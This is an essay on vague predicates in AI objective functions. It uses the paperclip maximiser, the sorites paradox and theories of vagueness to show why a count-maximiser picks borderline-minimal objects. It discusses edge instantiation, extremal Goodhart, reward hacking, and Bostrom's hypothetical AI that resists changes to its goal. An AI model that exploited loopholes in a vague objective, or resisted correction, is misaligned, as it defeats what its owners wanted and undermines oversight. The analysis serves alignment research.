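# Vague predicates in objective functions: what a maximiser does when its target has no sharp boundary

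## Maximisers, paperclips and the paradox of the heap

An ordinary steel paperclip weighs about one gram. A somewhat lighter one is still a paperclip, and a grain of steel dust is not, but the meaning of the word "paperclip" does not fix how much metal a paperclip needs. Philosophers call a word or concept like this a vague predicate, because it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. The stock examples are "bald", "tall", "old" and "heap". This vagueness causes no trouble for people who buy and use paperclips, because factories make clips that everyone recognises. It matters more for a machine whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible from a fixed supply of metal. One tonne of steel yields a million clips of one gram, or a hundred million clips of a hundredth of a gram, each about seven millimetres long, and nobody has settled whether the smaller ones count as paperclips.

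### The paperclip maximiser

Engineers often state a system's goal as an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system then tries to make large. (Where the outcomes are states or whole histories of the world, the usual name is "utility function".) Any system that searches for options scoring well on such a function is an optimiser. A maximiser is an optimiser that takes the option with the highest score, or with the highest expected score when the results are uncertain, whatever that option happens to be. The order "make as many paperclips as possible" amounts to a count objective, whose value is the number of things that fall under a predicate:

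U(outcome) = the number of paperclips in that outcome

The formula is exact about what to do with a number of paperclips. It is silent on which lumps of steel to count.

The best-known maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It far surpasses the best human brains in practically every field, but its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it resists any attempt to alter that goal. His point was that a highly intelligent system need not have human motives. Later in the paper, he suggests that well-meaning programmers could create such a system by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, and that it could turn the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

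LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a more exact definition. It is a reference entry on a discussion site for rationality and AI, and one of its editors is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The agent's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so one clip that lasts two years is worth as much as two clips that last a year each. To fit the definition, the agent must always prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It doesn't have to be able to survey every possible action.

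Many readers take the paperclip story to be about instructions, in which people tell a system to make paperclips and it does so without limit. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something else. In his version, people give the system some other goal, and its internal processes converge on a goal that looks arbitrary to a human, such as filling the universe with molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. Researchers call a badly chosen instruction a failure of outer alignment, and a system that ends up with a goal other than the one its makers gave it a failure of inner alignment. The revision history on LessWrong shows that editors credited the idea first to Bostrom's paper, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally to a post by Yudkowsky on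 the Extropians' mailing list.

The vagueness of "paperclip" bears on these stories very unequally. If nobody gave the squiggle-making system the word, then "paperclip" is only what onlookers call its products, and the question whether a squiggle is really a paperclip has no effect on what it does. For the system under instructions, the answer decides what it makes. (Both stories tend to end in very small objects, for a reason that has to do with counting rather than with paperclips.)

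The half-joking LessWrong essay *but what if we actually want to maximize paperclips* takes the goal literally and tries to define a paperclip. It notes that a definition that is too broad includes things that are not paperclips, while one that is too narrow describes a clip that nobody could produce. It also briefly mentions a "heap-like problem" about how much mass is enough for one paperclip. One commenter extended the question to systems that pursue happiness or consent, since they will also encounter new possibilities and something will have to decide whether those count.

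### The heap argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the paradox of the heap to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The argument is that one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no number of grains makes a heap.

The paperclip version goes downwards. Take a one-gram clip, about ten centimetres of wire bent into the usual loops, and file it away from one end, one microgram (a millionth of a gram) at a time. Each stroke shortens the wire by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

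1. The clip of one gram is a paperclip.
2. Removing one microgram never turns a paperclip into something that is not a paperclip.
3. Therefore the speck that remains when only one microgram is left is a paperclip.

P(n) means "the piece with n micrograms left is a paperclip". The premises are P(1,000,000) and, for every n above 1, "if P(n) then P(n − 1)". Applying modus ponens (the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B") 999,999 times gives P(1).

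Nobody would dispute that the one-gram clip is a paperclip. The second premise is nearly as hard to deny. Neither the eye nor an office scale could detect the loss of a microgram, nothing that anyone does with a paperclip depends on it, and a person who called the piece a paperclip before the stroke but not after could cite no difference to justify the change. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this feature of vague words tolerance, so we can call statement 2 the tolerance premise. Yet the conclusion is false. The speck is about a twentieth of a millimetre across, has no loops and could not hold two sheets of paper together, and no competent speaker of English would call it a paperclip.

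The same reasoning works in reverse. A speck is not a paperclip, and adding a microgram never turns a non-paperclip into a paperclip, so the one-gram clip is not a paperclip either. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have to count a trillion paperclips in a tonne of steel dust and none in a tonne of new clips.

The same kind of argument works with dimensions other than mass. It needs cases ordered along a dimension that affects whether the word applies, steps between them that seem too small to matter, and a word that is true at one end and false at the other. The LessWrong essay tries to avoid the problem by stipulating that a paperclip is any wire in the shape of Clippy, Microsoft's cartoon assistant, without the eyes. On that definition, mass may not matter until the wire is a single atom wide. But one can unbend the wire by a thousandth of a degree at a time, and it is again unclear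 how bent a wire must be to have that shape.

The obvious reply is to deny the tolerance premise, and there are good grounds for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the logician George Boolos's observation that such a premise has absurd consequences even apart from its role in the paradox. Here it implies that if the one-gram clip is a paperclip, then so is the speck. But if P(1,000,000) is true and P(1) is false, then by elementary arithmetic there is a least n for which the piece and everything heavier is a paperclip. Filing another ten-thousandth of a millimetre of wire off that piece would leave something that is not a paperclip. Williamson (2016), writing about heaps for general readers, says the idea that one grain sometimes makes the difference is also ridiculous. A competent speaker therefore seems obliged both to draw a line somewhere in the series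 and not to draw one.

A few philosophers have accepted the paradox and concluded that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who wanted an ideal language for logic, regarded vagueness as a defect to remove and held that logic does not apply to vague words. Their view does not explain what the ordinary word "paperclip" covers, though it will appeal to programmers. Most other replies accept that logic applies to the argument and look for the fault in the tolerance premise.

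### Borderline cases, and three things that are not vagueness

Somewhere in the filing, the clip has lost so much of its loops that it only half grips a sheet of paper. A borderline case is a thing to which a predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the ordinary facts are known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the filed clip is clearly a paperclip at 0.7 grams and above, clearly not one below 0.3 grams, and borderline in between. (A small clip with all its loops would have a lower range, since shape counts as well as mass.)

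A sharpening, which philosophers also call a "precisification", is an exact way of drawing the boundary that respects all the clear cases. "At least 0.5 grams" is a sharpening for the filed clip, and its threshold mass, the least mass it allows a paperclip to have, is 0.5 grams. "At least two grams" is not a sharpening, because it excludes every ordinary clip in the box.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who gave the modern account of borderline cases in 1902, attributed the uncertainty to speakers' habits of language, which are themselves indeterminate. The threshold was never fixed because people don't develop criteria where nobody needs a decision. According to the *Vagueness* entry, borderline cases should therefore turn up mostly in unfamiliar situations. An office worker sorting a drawer hardly ever meets one, but a maximiser searches through every arrangement of the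 metal it can work out, including those that no speaker of English has ever had reason to classify.

People easily confuse vagueness with other faults in an instruction, such as ambiguity, where a word has several meanings. 1000-Word Philosophy (2019) gives the example of "rich", which can mean wealthy or full of flavour. When it means wealthy it is also vague, even if one asks only who is rich for the head of a Fortune 500 company. "Paperclip" can mean the wire object or the icon that marks an email attachment. If a system's owner wanted the wire kind and it filled its disks with icons, he could correct the mistake by saying which sense he meant. He cannot remove vagueness this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. It may be sensible for the owner to set a threshold of 0.5 grams, but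 he would then be making a new rule rather than reporting what the word already meant.

Ignorance means not knowing a fact that could be found out. Someone who does not know whether a sealed tin holds a new clip or a filed-down stub can open it and see. Some cases look borderline only because of the test used. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. No such test helps with the half-gram remnant, because its owner could weigh it, photograph it and map it atom by atom and be no surer whether to call it a paperclip.

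A misspecified target is clear but wrong. Suppose an owner wants clips that hold paper but writes "pieces of steel weighing at least half a gram". A scale can settle nearly every case, and a machine given a tonne of steel earns the top score by sawing it into two million half-gram lumps that the owner does not want. An owner who replaces "paperclip" with an exact rule to eliminate borderline cases may well end up with a misspecified rule like this one.

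### Three accounts of the tolerance premise

Epistemicism is the view that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Perhaps the filed clip stops being a paperclip at exactly 512,408 micrograms. The tolerance premise is then false, but only at one stroke of the file. Timothy Williamson, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that the whole pattern of speakers' dispositions to use a word fixes its boundary, in a way too complex for anyone to trace. He also argues that knowledge here is inexact, so a person can know that a piece is a paperclip only if a piece one microgram lighter is a paperclip too. Otherwise the belief was right by luck. This explains rather well why the premise seems true, since nobody could ever knowingly identify the stroke that falsifies it. The account also preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true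 or false. Even its defenders grant that it is hard to believe. Critics add that if the boundary is unknowable, the function that leads from usage to the boundary must be too, because the only way to check a candidate function would be to see whether it gave the right boundary.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed for vague language in the 1970s, treats the indeterminacy as real and places it in the meaning of the word. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For the filed clip, the admissible thresholds run from 300,000 to 700,000 micrograms, some 400,000 of them. "The half-gram remnant is a paperclip" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "The remnant either is a paperclip or is not" is true on all of them, so it is true even though neither half is. The tolerance premise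 is false because on every sharpening some stroke ends the paperclip, but the stroke is different each time. Any single step, say from 500,000 to 499,999, fails on just one of the 400,000 sharpenings, which goes some way towards explaining why each step looks safe. Supervaluationism therefore implies, oddly, that it is true that some microgram is the last that matters, but not true of any particular microgram that it is the last. Many people find this no easier to believe than the epistemicist's hidden line.

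Degree theories give up the assumption that truth is all or nothing. A thing falls under a predicate to some degree of membership from 0 to 1. Suppose the filed clip is a paperclip to degree 1 at 0.7 grams and to degree 0 at 0.3 grams, with a steady decline in between, so that the half-gram remnant has degree 0.5. Each stroke within that range then lowers the degree by 1/400,000. On a common rule, due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by the amount by which its second part is less true than its first. Each step therefore has degree 0.9999975, and so does the tolerance premise as a whole, if a general statement is as true as its least true instance. Someone who treats the premise as fully true makes an error of 0.0000025 at each step, which is negligible once but adds up to 1 over 400,000 steps. Of the three accounts, this one gives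 the most natural explanation of why people find the argument convincing. It handles compound statements less well. On the usual rules, "the remnant is a paperclip and is not a paperclip" takes the lower of the degrees of its two halves, here 0.5, so a contradiction counts as half true, whereas supervaluationists can say that it is false.

The accounts agree that the tolerance premise is not wholly true, but disagree about why. If the predicate has a hidden boundary, the maximiser has an unknown threshold to work with. If the predicate's meaning has not been fully decided, the maximiser has a set of thresholds. If the predicate applies by degrees, the maximiser has a curve.

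### The edge of the borderline region

The figures of 0.3 and 0.7 grams were invented, and no study of English could supply correct ones. If the filed clip is clearly a paperclip at 700,000 micrograms, it is hard to accept that it is only a borderline case at 699,999. There are borderline cases of being a borderline case, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, just as there are moments when nobody can say whether twilight has begun.

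Higher-order vagueness is most serious for supervaluationism, which relies on the set of admissible sharpenings, because "admissible" is itself open to a heap argument. If a minimum mass of 700,000 micrograms respects the clear cases, then surely 700,001 does too; repeat this often enough and a minimum of two grams becomes admissible, which would mean an ordinary clip is not a paperclip. Degree theories face the same difficulty in saying where full membership ends and in choosing one curve over another almost like it. Adding a middle category between true and false only moves the line to the border between "true" and "in between", and adding any finite number of further categories only postpones the problem. Epistemicists are better placed, though they too must say that nobody knows exactly where the unknowable region starts.

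Some philosophers doubt that there is any higher-order vagueness to explain. Diana Raffman points out that people do not ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. She also has some evidence that classing a thing as borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people also avoid repeating "know" ("she knows that he knows that she knows") because such phrases are confusing, even though they make sense. The defenders seem to have the stronger case, since "borderline" behaves in a heap argument just as "heap" does. A programmer who gives a machine the list of thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 grams, to avoid drawing one arbitrary line, has drawn two arbitrary lines instead, at 0.3 and 0.7 grams.

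## Why maximising a count favours the smallest thing that qualifies

Suppose a machine has a mass M of metal and bends all of it into paperclips of mass m, wasting nothing. The number of clips is

N = M/m

The total mass of metal, M, is fixed, so the only way to raise the number of clips, N, is to lower the mass of each clip, m. Reducing m from 1 gram to 0.9 grams raises the yield of a tonne from 1,000,000 clips to about 1,111,000. Reducing it from 0.2 grams to 0.1 grams saves the same tenth of a gram per clip, but raises the yield from 5 million to 10 million. The gain from each further saving grows as the clips get smaller (the slope of M/m is −M/m²), so shrinking the clips raises the count at every size. Mixing sizes doesn't help, because any metal above the minimum in one clip could have gone towards another.

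Only the rule about what counts as a paperclip stops the maximiser from making ever smaller clips. On a sharpening with threshold mass t, clips of mass m score M/m if m is at least t and zero otherwise. The score rises as the clips shrink, up to a maximum of M/t when each clip has exactly the threshold mass.

### A tonne of metal

Suppose a maximiser has a tonne of steel (1,000,000 grams), and three sharpenings of "paperclip" set the minimum mass at 1 gram, 0.1 grams and 1 milligram. These thresholds apply to small clips with all their loops, not to filed-down remnants. One gram is slightly too strict, since a clip a little lighter is plainly still a paperclip, but it keeps the figures round. The scores are as follows.

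| Plan for the tonne | Threshold 1 g | Threshold 0.1 g | Threshold 1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of 1 g | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clips of 0.1 g | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Clips of 1 mg | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

The best counts on the three sharpenings are therefore 10^6, 10^7 and 10^9. A clip of one milligram is about three millimetres long, with wire not much thicker than a sheet of paper. A tonne of them scores a billion on the most lenient sharpening and zero on the other two. (How a machine should weigh the three columns against each other is a separate problem.)

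A sharpening has to respect the clear cases, so its threshold can only fall in the borderline region or at its edge. A count maximiser gives every clip exactly the threshold mass, so it uses the whole tonne on borderline cases under every sharpening except the strictest, where it makes the smallest clear paperclips. Because its clips all have the same mass, they qualify or fail together. If somebody raised the threshold from 0.9 grams to 0.95, a maximiser that had made every clip at exactly 0.9 grams would lose all of its output, while a factory whose clips vary a little around one gram would lose only some.

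Human makers also have a reason to use less steel per clip, since they earn more from a tonne if it yields more clips. But a clip must hold paper to sell, and anybody would call even the lightest clip that sells a paperclip, so the vagueness of the word never affects what they make.

People rewarded for a bare count behave more like the machine. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. Its members have limited time, so they end up flooding the journals with variations of the same paper. Their limited resource is research time rather than metal, and how little research can count as a paper is about as unclear as how little metal can count as a paperclip.

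### When size is worth something

Each clip may also have a worth that depends on its size. Call it w(m). The value of the whole tonne is then

V(m) = (M/m) × w(m)

Here w could be the clip's strength, its price, how long it lasts, or the degree to which it counts as a paperclip. A bare count sets w to 1 for everything that qualifies. Since V(m) is M times w(m)/m, the best clip has the most worth per gram.

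Shrinking the clips therefore raises V wherever w rises less than proportionally with m. If a clip with 10 per cent more metal is worth only 5 per cent more, the same metal is worth more as smaller clips, but if the clip is worth 20 per cent more, the metal is worth more as larger ones. The slope of V has the same sign as m × w′(m) − w(m), so V has its turning point where a one per cent rise in mass brings a one per cent rise in worth.

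An objective that measures the total mass of paperclips, with w(m) = m, therefore does not favour the smallest clips. V(m) is M for every size that qualifies, so a tonne of small clips is worth as much as a tonne of large ones. The choice of size then depends on whatever else the machine has to economise on. If bending each clip takes a little energy, the machine will prefer a few large clips, and in the end perhaps a single clip weighing a tonne. Whether something that size is a paperclip is no clearer than whether a three-millimetre one is, so the vagueness can return at the upper end.

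### Clips that last

A paperclip maximiser on LessWrong's definition counts clip-seconds rather than clips, so w is the clip's lifetime, and the result depends on how steeply lifetime rises with mass. Suppose, for illustration, that a clip of m grams lasts 100 × m²/(m² + 25) years. Extra metal then greatly extends the lifetime of a small clip, but the gain shrinks as clips get larger and their lifetimes approach a century. The table gives the totals in clip-years.

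| Mass of each clip | Number from a tonne | Lifetime of each | Total clip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 1,000,000,000 | 2 minutes | 4,000 |
| 0.1 g | 10,000,000 | 15 days | 400,000 |
| 1 g | 1,000,000 | 3.8 years | 3.8 million |
| 5 g | 200,000 | 50 years | 10 million |
| 20 g | 50,000 | 94 years | 4.7 million |

The best clip weighs five grams, about the size of the jumbo clips that stationers sell. This is well above all three thresholds, so the plan gets the same score under all three sharpenings, and no plan scores higher under any of them. The word "paperclip" is still vague, but the vagueness does no harm here because making clips closer to the boundary would not raise the score.

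The result depends on the steep rise, and real clips may not have one. If rust removes the same depth of metal each year, a clip's lifetime is proportional to the thickness of its wire. For clips of the same shape, that thickness grows only as the cube root of the mass. A milligram clip then lasts a tenth as long as a one-gram clip, but a tonne of metal makes a thousand times as many, so it yields a hundred times the clip-years. The machine still favours clips near the threshold, though less strongly than when it maximises a bare count. If it can remake broken clips without loss, the preference is as strong as for a bare count, because the machine can keep M/m clips in existence all the time.

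### The smallest, the largest and the limit

The LessWrong essay that takes the paperclip goal literally considers durability at three sizes. The smallest clip, a wire one atom wide, would stop being a paperclip as soon as a single atom moved out of place. This suggests that lifetime rises steeply with size at the very bottom of the scale, though probably far below the sizes in question, since even a one-milligram clip contains around ten billion billion atoms.

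Planet-sized clips would last much longer and avoid the essay's "heap-like" problem, but gravity would melt their cores. It would bend even a moon-sized clip out of shape, so the essay puts the upper limit at around the size of Australia. The essay says that enough ordinary-sized clips in one place would collapse into a planet, while cosmic rays would wear down the rest faster than anybody could replace them. It concludes that maximising paperclips is impossible.

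Its author later added that the post was a joke, but several commenters took its conclusion seriously and answered it. One correctly pointed out that maximising something means increasing it as much as possible, and that limits on the size and stability of paperclips determine what the maximum looks like. The laws of physics do rule out the infinite number of paperclips that was the goal in the essay, but a finite amount of metal allows only finitely many arrangements, so at least one of them must score highest.

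The argument about decay fails for a similar reason. If a machine makes r clips a year and each lasts L years, the stock settles at r × L, because at that level as many clips break as the machine makes. Clips break faster than the machine makes them only while the stock is above that level. The best combination of r and L still gives a maximum.

The commenter's reply also has a gap. Physics may limit how thin a wire can be, but M/m depends on the least mass a paperclip can have, and physics doesn't determine that. Each sharpening of "paperclip" gives a maximum, but if the word has no exact boundary, there may be no single maximum number of paperclips.

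### Edge instantiation

Writers on AI safety call the general pattern edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as the tendency of a maximising solution to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, where people would consider it a very unnatural instance of what they had in mind, or not an instance at all. Its main example comes from the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal that AI systems learn the goal of making humans smile from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The count is again M/m, so the plan with the most faces is the one with the smallest faces.

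The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, attributes the pattern to the features of a solution that an objective leaves out, because maximising the objective will often set them to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, every feature uses resources and has a lowest possible value. When an optimiser has maximised its objective, each feature that the objective omits is at its lowest value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce that feature further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. A count of paperclips omits their size, so a maximiser makes them as small as possible.

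How much damage this does depends on where the minimum lies. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is their sum, but the objective includes only happiness. If the optimiser starts with three units of each, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with two of each, it ends in the same place, but the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can fall by only two units while happiness rises by about 2.25.

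In this model, someone supplies the lowest value in advance as an exact number. For the size of a paperclip, that number is the threshold mass, which the meaning of "paperclip" leaves open. If the threshold is 0.5 grams, the owner of the tonne gets two million small but usable clips, whereas if it is one milligram, he gets something closer to grit.

Arbital distinguishes the drive to extremes from ambiguity in the instructions. A machine that picked at random from everything people might call a smile would still face unclear instructions, and could sometimes pick an odd one. A maximiser would systematically "exploit" the ambiguity by picking odd smiles, because they score highest. The same holds for vagueness, since a machine that chose its clip sizes at random from those on sale would hardly ever make a borderline case.

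### Extremal Goodhart

A related idea is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list four ways this can happen, two of which are easy to confuse. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is always an imperfect guide, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal well in ordinary cases, but optimisation pushes beyond the range where it does.

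The count can abruptly stop measuring what the owner wants. Suppose he wants to use his tonne to fasten stacks of paper. With 1-gram clips he can fasten a million stacks, and with 0.8-gram clips, which grip nearly as well, he can fasten 1.25 million. Over that range, the number of clips is a very good measure of what he wants. At some lower weight the clips stop gripping, and at one milligram he has a billion clips and no fastened stacks. He could not have predicted this from records of the ordinary range. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language model training, where a high score goes with real quality early on but stops doing so once the model reaches unfamiliar regions.

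El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether the break does harm depends on how often extremely large gaps between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. Pushing the measure further is useless for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful in the strong form, which long tails favour. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also describe a benign form, which they credit to Majka and El-Mhamdi, where optimisation keeps helping because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps. They argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because nobody can measure the gap in advance. That conclusion goes further than the proofs, which cover particular families of distributions. The milligram clips belong to the harmful kind, since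 every one of the billion is part of the gap.

### Where there may be no fact about success

The owner who wants his papers fastened has a clear goal, so he can see that the objective he gave the machine fails to meet it. A collector who wants as many paperclips as possible, for their own sake, gives the machine exactly that goal. The machine makes him a billion wire objects of one milligram each, and he is unsure whether he has a billion paperclips or none.

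If one milligram is in the borderline region, supervaluationists will say that neither answer is true, epistemicists that one is right but nobody can find out which, and degree theorists that he has succeeded to some degree. He could not settle the matter by inspecting the clips on any of these accounts. In the usual examples of edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to an outcome that fails the goal. Vagueness adds a further case, because optimising for a vague goal can lead to an outcome for which there may be no fact about whether the goal was met.

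The formal models of Goodhart's law leave this out because they assume a true goal that gives every outcome a number. Maier and colleagues observe that human preferences are vague and leave many edge cases implicit, but their analysis still depends on the size of the gap between measure and goal. For a machine that counts milligram clips, that gap is zero on the most lenient sharpening of the collector's goal and a billion on the other two. Neth allows for many equally good true utility functions, but only if they differ just in scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such functions rank all outcomes the same way, whereas the best plan for the tonne depends on which of the three sharpenings is used.

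### Whether slightly wrong objectives fail badly

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an objective matter as much as these examples suggest. She points out that people's values differ, yet we don't usually consider a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe. She adds that the standard examples of disaster leave out a whole component of value, such as boredom, which is like drawing a face without a nose, whereas the faces generated by machine-learning systems that learn from many examples nearly always have noses.

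Grace's point about faces is fair, but it only concerns typical outputs. A generator samples from the faces it has learned to produce, whereas a maximiser would look for the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face, and that image might be nothing like a typical one. Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will be maximisers in this strict sense. If she is right, they will tend less towards cases that barely qualify, however vague the target is.

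A true maximiser still gets a nearly optimal result if its objective is nearly right for every outcome it could bring about. If the score it uses is never more than ε away from the true value of any such outcome, then at worst the score overrates the outcome the maximiser picks by ε and underrates the best outcome by ε, so the maximiser loses at most 2ε.

Two sharpenings can be almost identical and still fail this condition. If the true threshold is 0.501 grams and the machine uses 0.5, the two rules agree about nearly every piece of wire. But the machine's threshold is slightly too lenient, so it makes two million clips of 0.5 grams, all of them too light, and scores zero. If its threshold is instead slightly too strict, at 0.501 grams when the true one is 0.5, it makes about 1,996,000 clips, all of which qualify, and loses only 0.2 per cent of the possible score. In the lifetime example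 neither error would matter, because both rules give the five-gram clip the same score.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how general this kind of failure is. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches, which allow four arrangements. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a maximiser picks the crash. They also prove that where outcomes vary continuously, an objective can be arbitrarily close to the true one, except in a tiny region, and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the worst outcome.

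Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist. The one in their proof has a narrow spike at the worst outcome, and they don't consider it a natural result of training, which leaves some room for the objection. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, likewise says that the extremal Goodhart argument is not airtight, since its proponents need to explain when and why the measure and the goal diverge. The explanation for a count objective is simply that M/m is highest for the lightest clips the rule allows, which requires no contrived spike.

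The objection also holds for machines with few options. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and limiting a system's capabilities to the right degree produces good results even with a flawed objective. A machine that can only cut standard wire and bend it around a standard former will turn the tonne into a million ordinary clips. If its owner later gives it finer wire and a smaller former, its best plan under the same objective will be to make the smallest clips that qualify.

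## What counts as one paperclip, and as the same paperclip later

A minimum mass determines which pieces of steel are heavy enough to be paperclips, but not how many paperclips there are. Suppose a program counts every piece of clip-shaped steel wire that weighs at least 0.7 grams. Even before it is filed, a one-gram clip contains the piece that would be left after filing off one microgram, the piece that would be left after filing off two, and so on down to 0.7 grams. All these pieces pass the test, so the program would count 300,001 paperclips, including the whole clip, where a person would count one.

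A count therefore also needs rules of individuation, which settle where one thing ends and another begins, and so how many there are. An objective that covers a period of time may also need a persistence condition, which is what a thing must keep to remain the same thing.

### The problem of the many

The philosopher Peter Geach raised a similar problem about counting cats. A cat called Tibbles, which has 1,000 hairs, sits alone on a mat. If somebody plucked one hair, what remained would clearly be a cat. Geach argued that plucking a hair cannot create a cat, so the remainder must have been a cat already. The same argument applies to every other hair, and this gives 1,001 cats on the mat, counting Tibbles with all 1,000 hairs.

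Lewis (1999; first published 1993), in *Many, but almost one*, answers that plucking the hair turns what was only part of a cat into a whole cat, without creating a new one. By the same reasoning, the 999,999-microgram piece of the filed clip is most of a paperclip before the first stroke and a whole paperclip after it.

The answer fails when it is unclear where the whole ends, as when Tibbles is shedding and has 1,000 loose hairs that are neither clearly part of her nor clearly separate. In 1980 Peter Unger called this general difficulty the "problem of the many". A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. Treating them all alike means accepting either that there are many clouds or that there are none.

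A paperclip has the same kind of edge on an atomic scale. Between the iron that is firmly part of the wire and the rust that merely rests on it, there are atoms that neither clearly belong to the clip nor clearly don't. If there are k doubtful atoms, each can be in or out independently of the rest, which gives 2^k overlapping candidates. For k = 100, the number is

2^100 = 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376

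or about 1.27 × 10^30. That is over a hundred times the number of atoms in a tonne of steel. An objective that counted candidates would award this score for one clip.

Counting every candidate as a paperclip would change the best use of the metal. Two clips with 100 doubtful atoms each provide 2 × 2^100 candidates, while a single clip with 200 provides 2^200. The machine would do best to collect all the doubtful atoms on one clip, so it would rust that clip to create more of them.

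Unger later wrote, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, that the key ideas of his 1980 paper had little to do with heap arguments. Jones (2010) writes in *Too Many Cats* that Lewis subtly altered Unger's puzzle by bringing in vagueness about boundaries. Vagueness and Unger's puzzle need different remedies. A threshold mass of exactly 0.5 grams settles how heavy a paperclip must be, but all 2^100 candidates for a one-gram clip pass it, since they differ by at most a hundred atoms.

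Unger concluded that there are no clouds, nor most other ordinary things. If he was right, there are no paperclips either, so every plan scores zero and a maximiser has no basis for choosing between them. Openshaw, in *Thinking about Many*, instead accepts a vast number of nearly indiscernible objects wherever we see one coffee cup. Defenders of this view can say that ordinary counting leaves most of them out, much as "there's no beer" leaves out the beer in other people's houses. That may make it acceptable for a speaker to say there is one cup, but a program that counted everything in its domain would still return 2^100.

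One could also deny that the rival collections of atoms make up any object. The philosopher Ned Markosian holds that some collections compose a thing and others don't, and that nothing further explains why. But as Squires (2024) points out in restating Unger's argument about clouds, the rival collections are almost exactly alike, and such tiny differences presumably can't determine whether something exists.

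### Getting the count back to one

Lewis defends two replies that keep the ordinary answer, and he thinks they work best together. One is to count things as almost identical when they share almost all their parts. "There is one paperclip here" is then close enough to the truth if there is a paperclip and every paperclip here is almost identical to it. Any two of the 2^100 candidates differ by at most a hundred of some 10^22 atoms, so they easily count as one.

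Lewis concedes that a series of small differences can lead from one thing to another that shares nothing with it. This is a serious defect in a counting rule for a program. Suppose that two of the 300,001 pieces inside the one-gram clip are nearly identical when the lighter has at least 80 per cent of the mass of the heavier. The 0.85-gram piece is then nearly identical to all the others, so the rule gives a count of one paperclip. But the 0.7-gram piece and the whole clip are not nearly identical, and every other piece is nearly identical to at least one of them, so the rule also gives a count of two. If the standard is 99 per cent, the rule allows counts of both 18 and 36.

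In a footnote, Lewis describes a related way of counting, by things that don't overlap. Someone who draws both diagonals of a square can truthfully say that there are four triangles, although there are also four larger ones. The four small triangles share no area, and every other triangle overlaps at least one of them. Dan López de Sa, in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014), argues that Lewis should have dropped his other reply and kept this part of his view. This rule can also give more than one answer. Two large triangles that together fill the square don't overlap either, and every other triangle overlaps at least one of them, so the rule allows "two" as well as "four".

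Lewis's other reply is supervaluationist. Each sharpening of "paperclip" picks exactly one of the 2^100 candidates, so "There is exactly one paperclip here" is true on every sharpening, even though no candidate is picked on all of them. Lewis admits that this is peculiar, and compares it to owing someone a horse but no particular horse.

The reply covers cases that near-identity does not. Lewis's example is a house that may or may not include its attached garage. A paperclip in a thick plastic sleeve is similar. The sleeve might add a third to the clip's weight, so the clip with the sleeve and the clip without it are not nearly identical. But on every sharpening, exactly one of them counts as a paperclip, so the count is always one.

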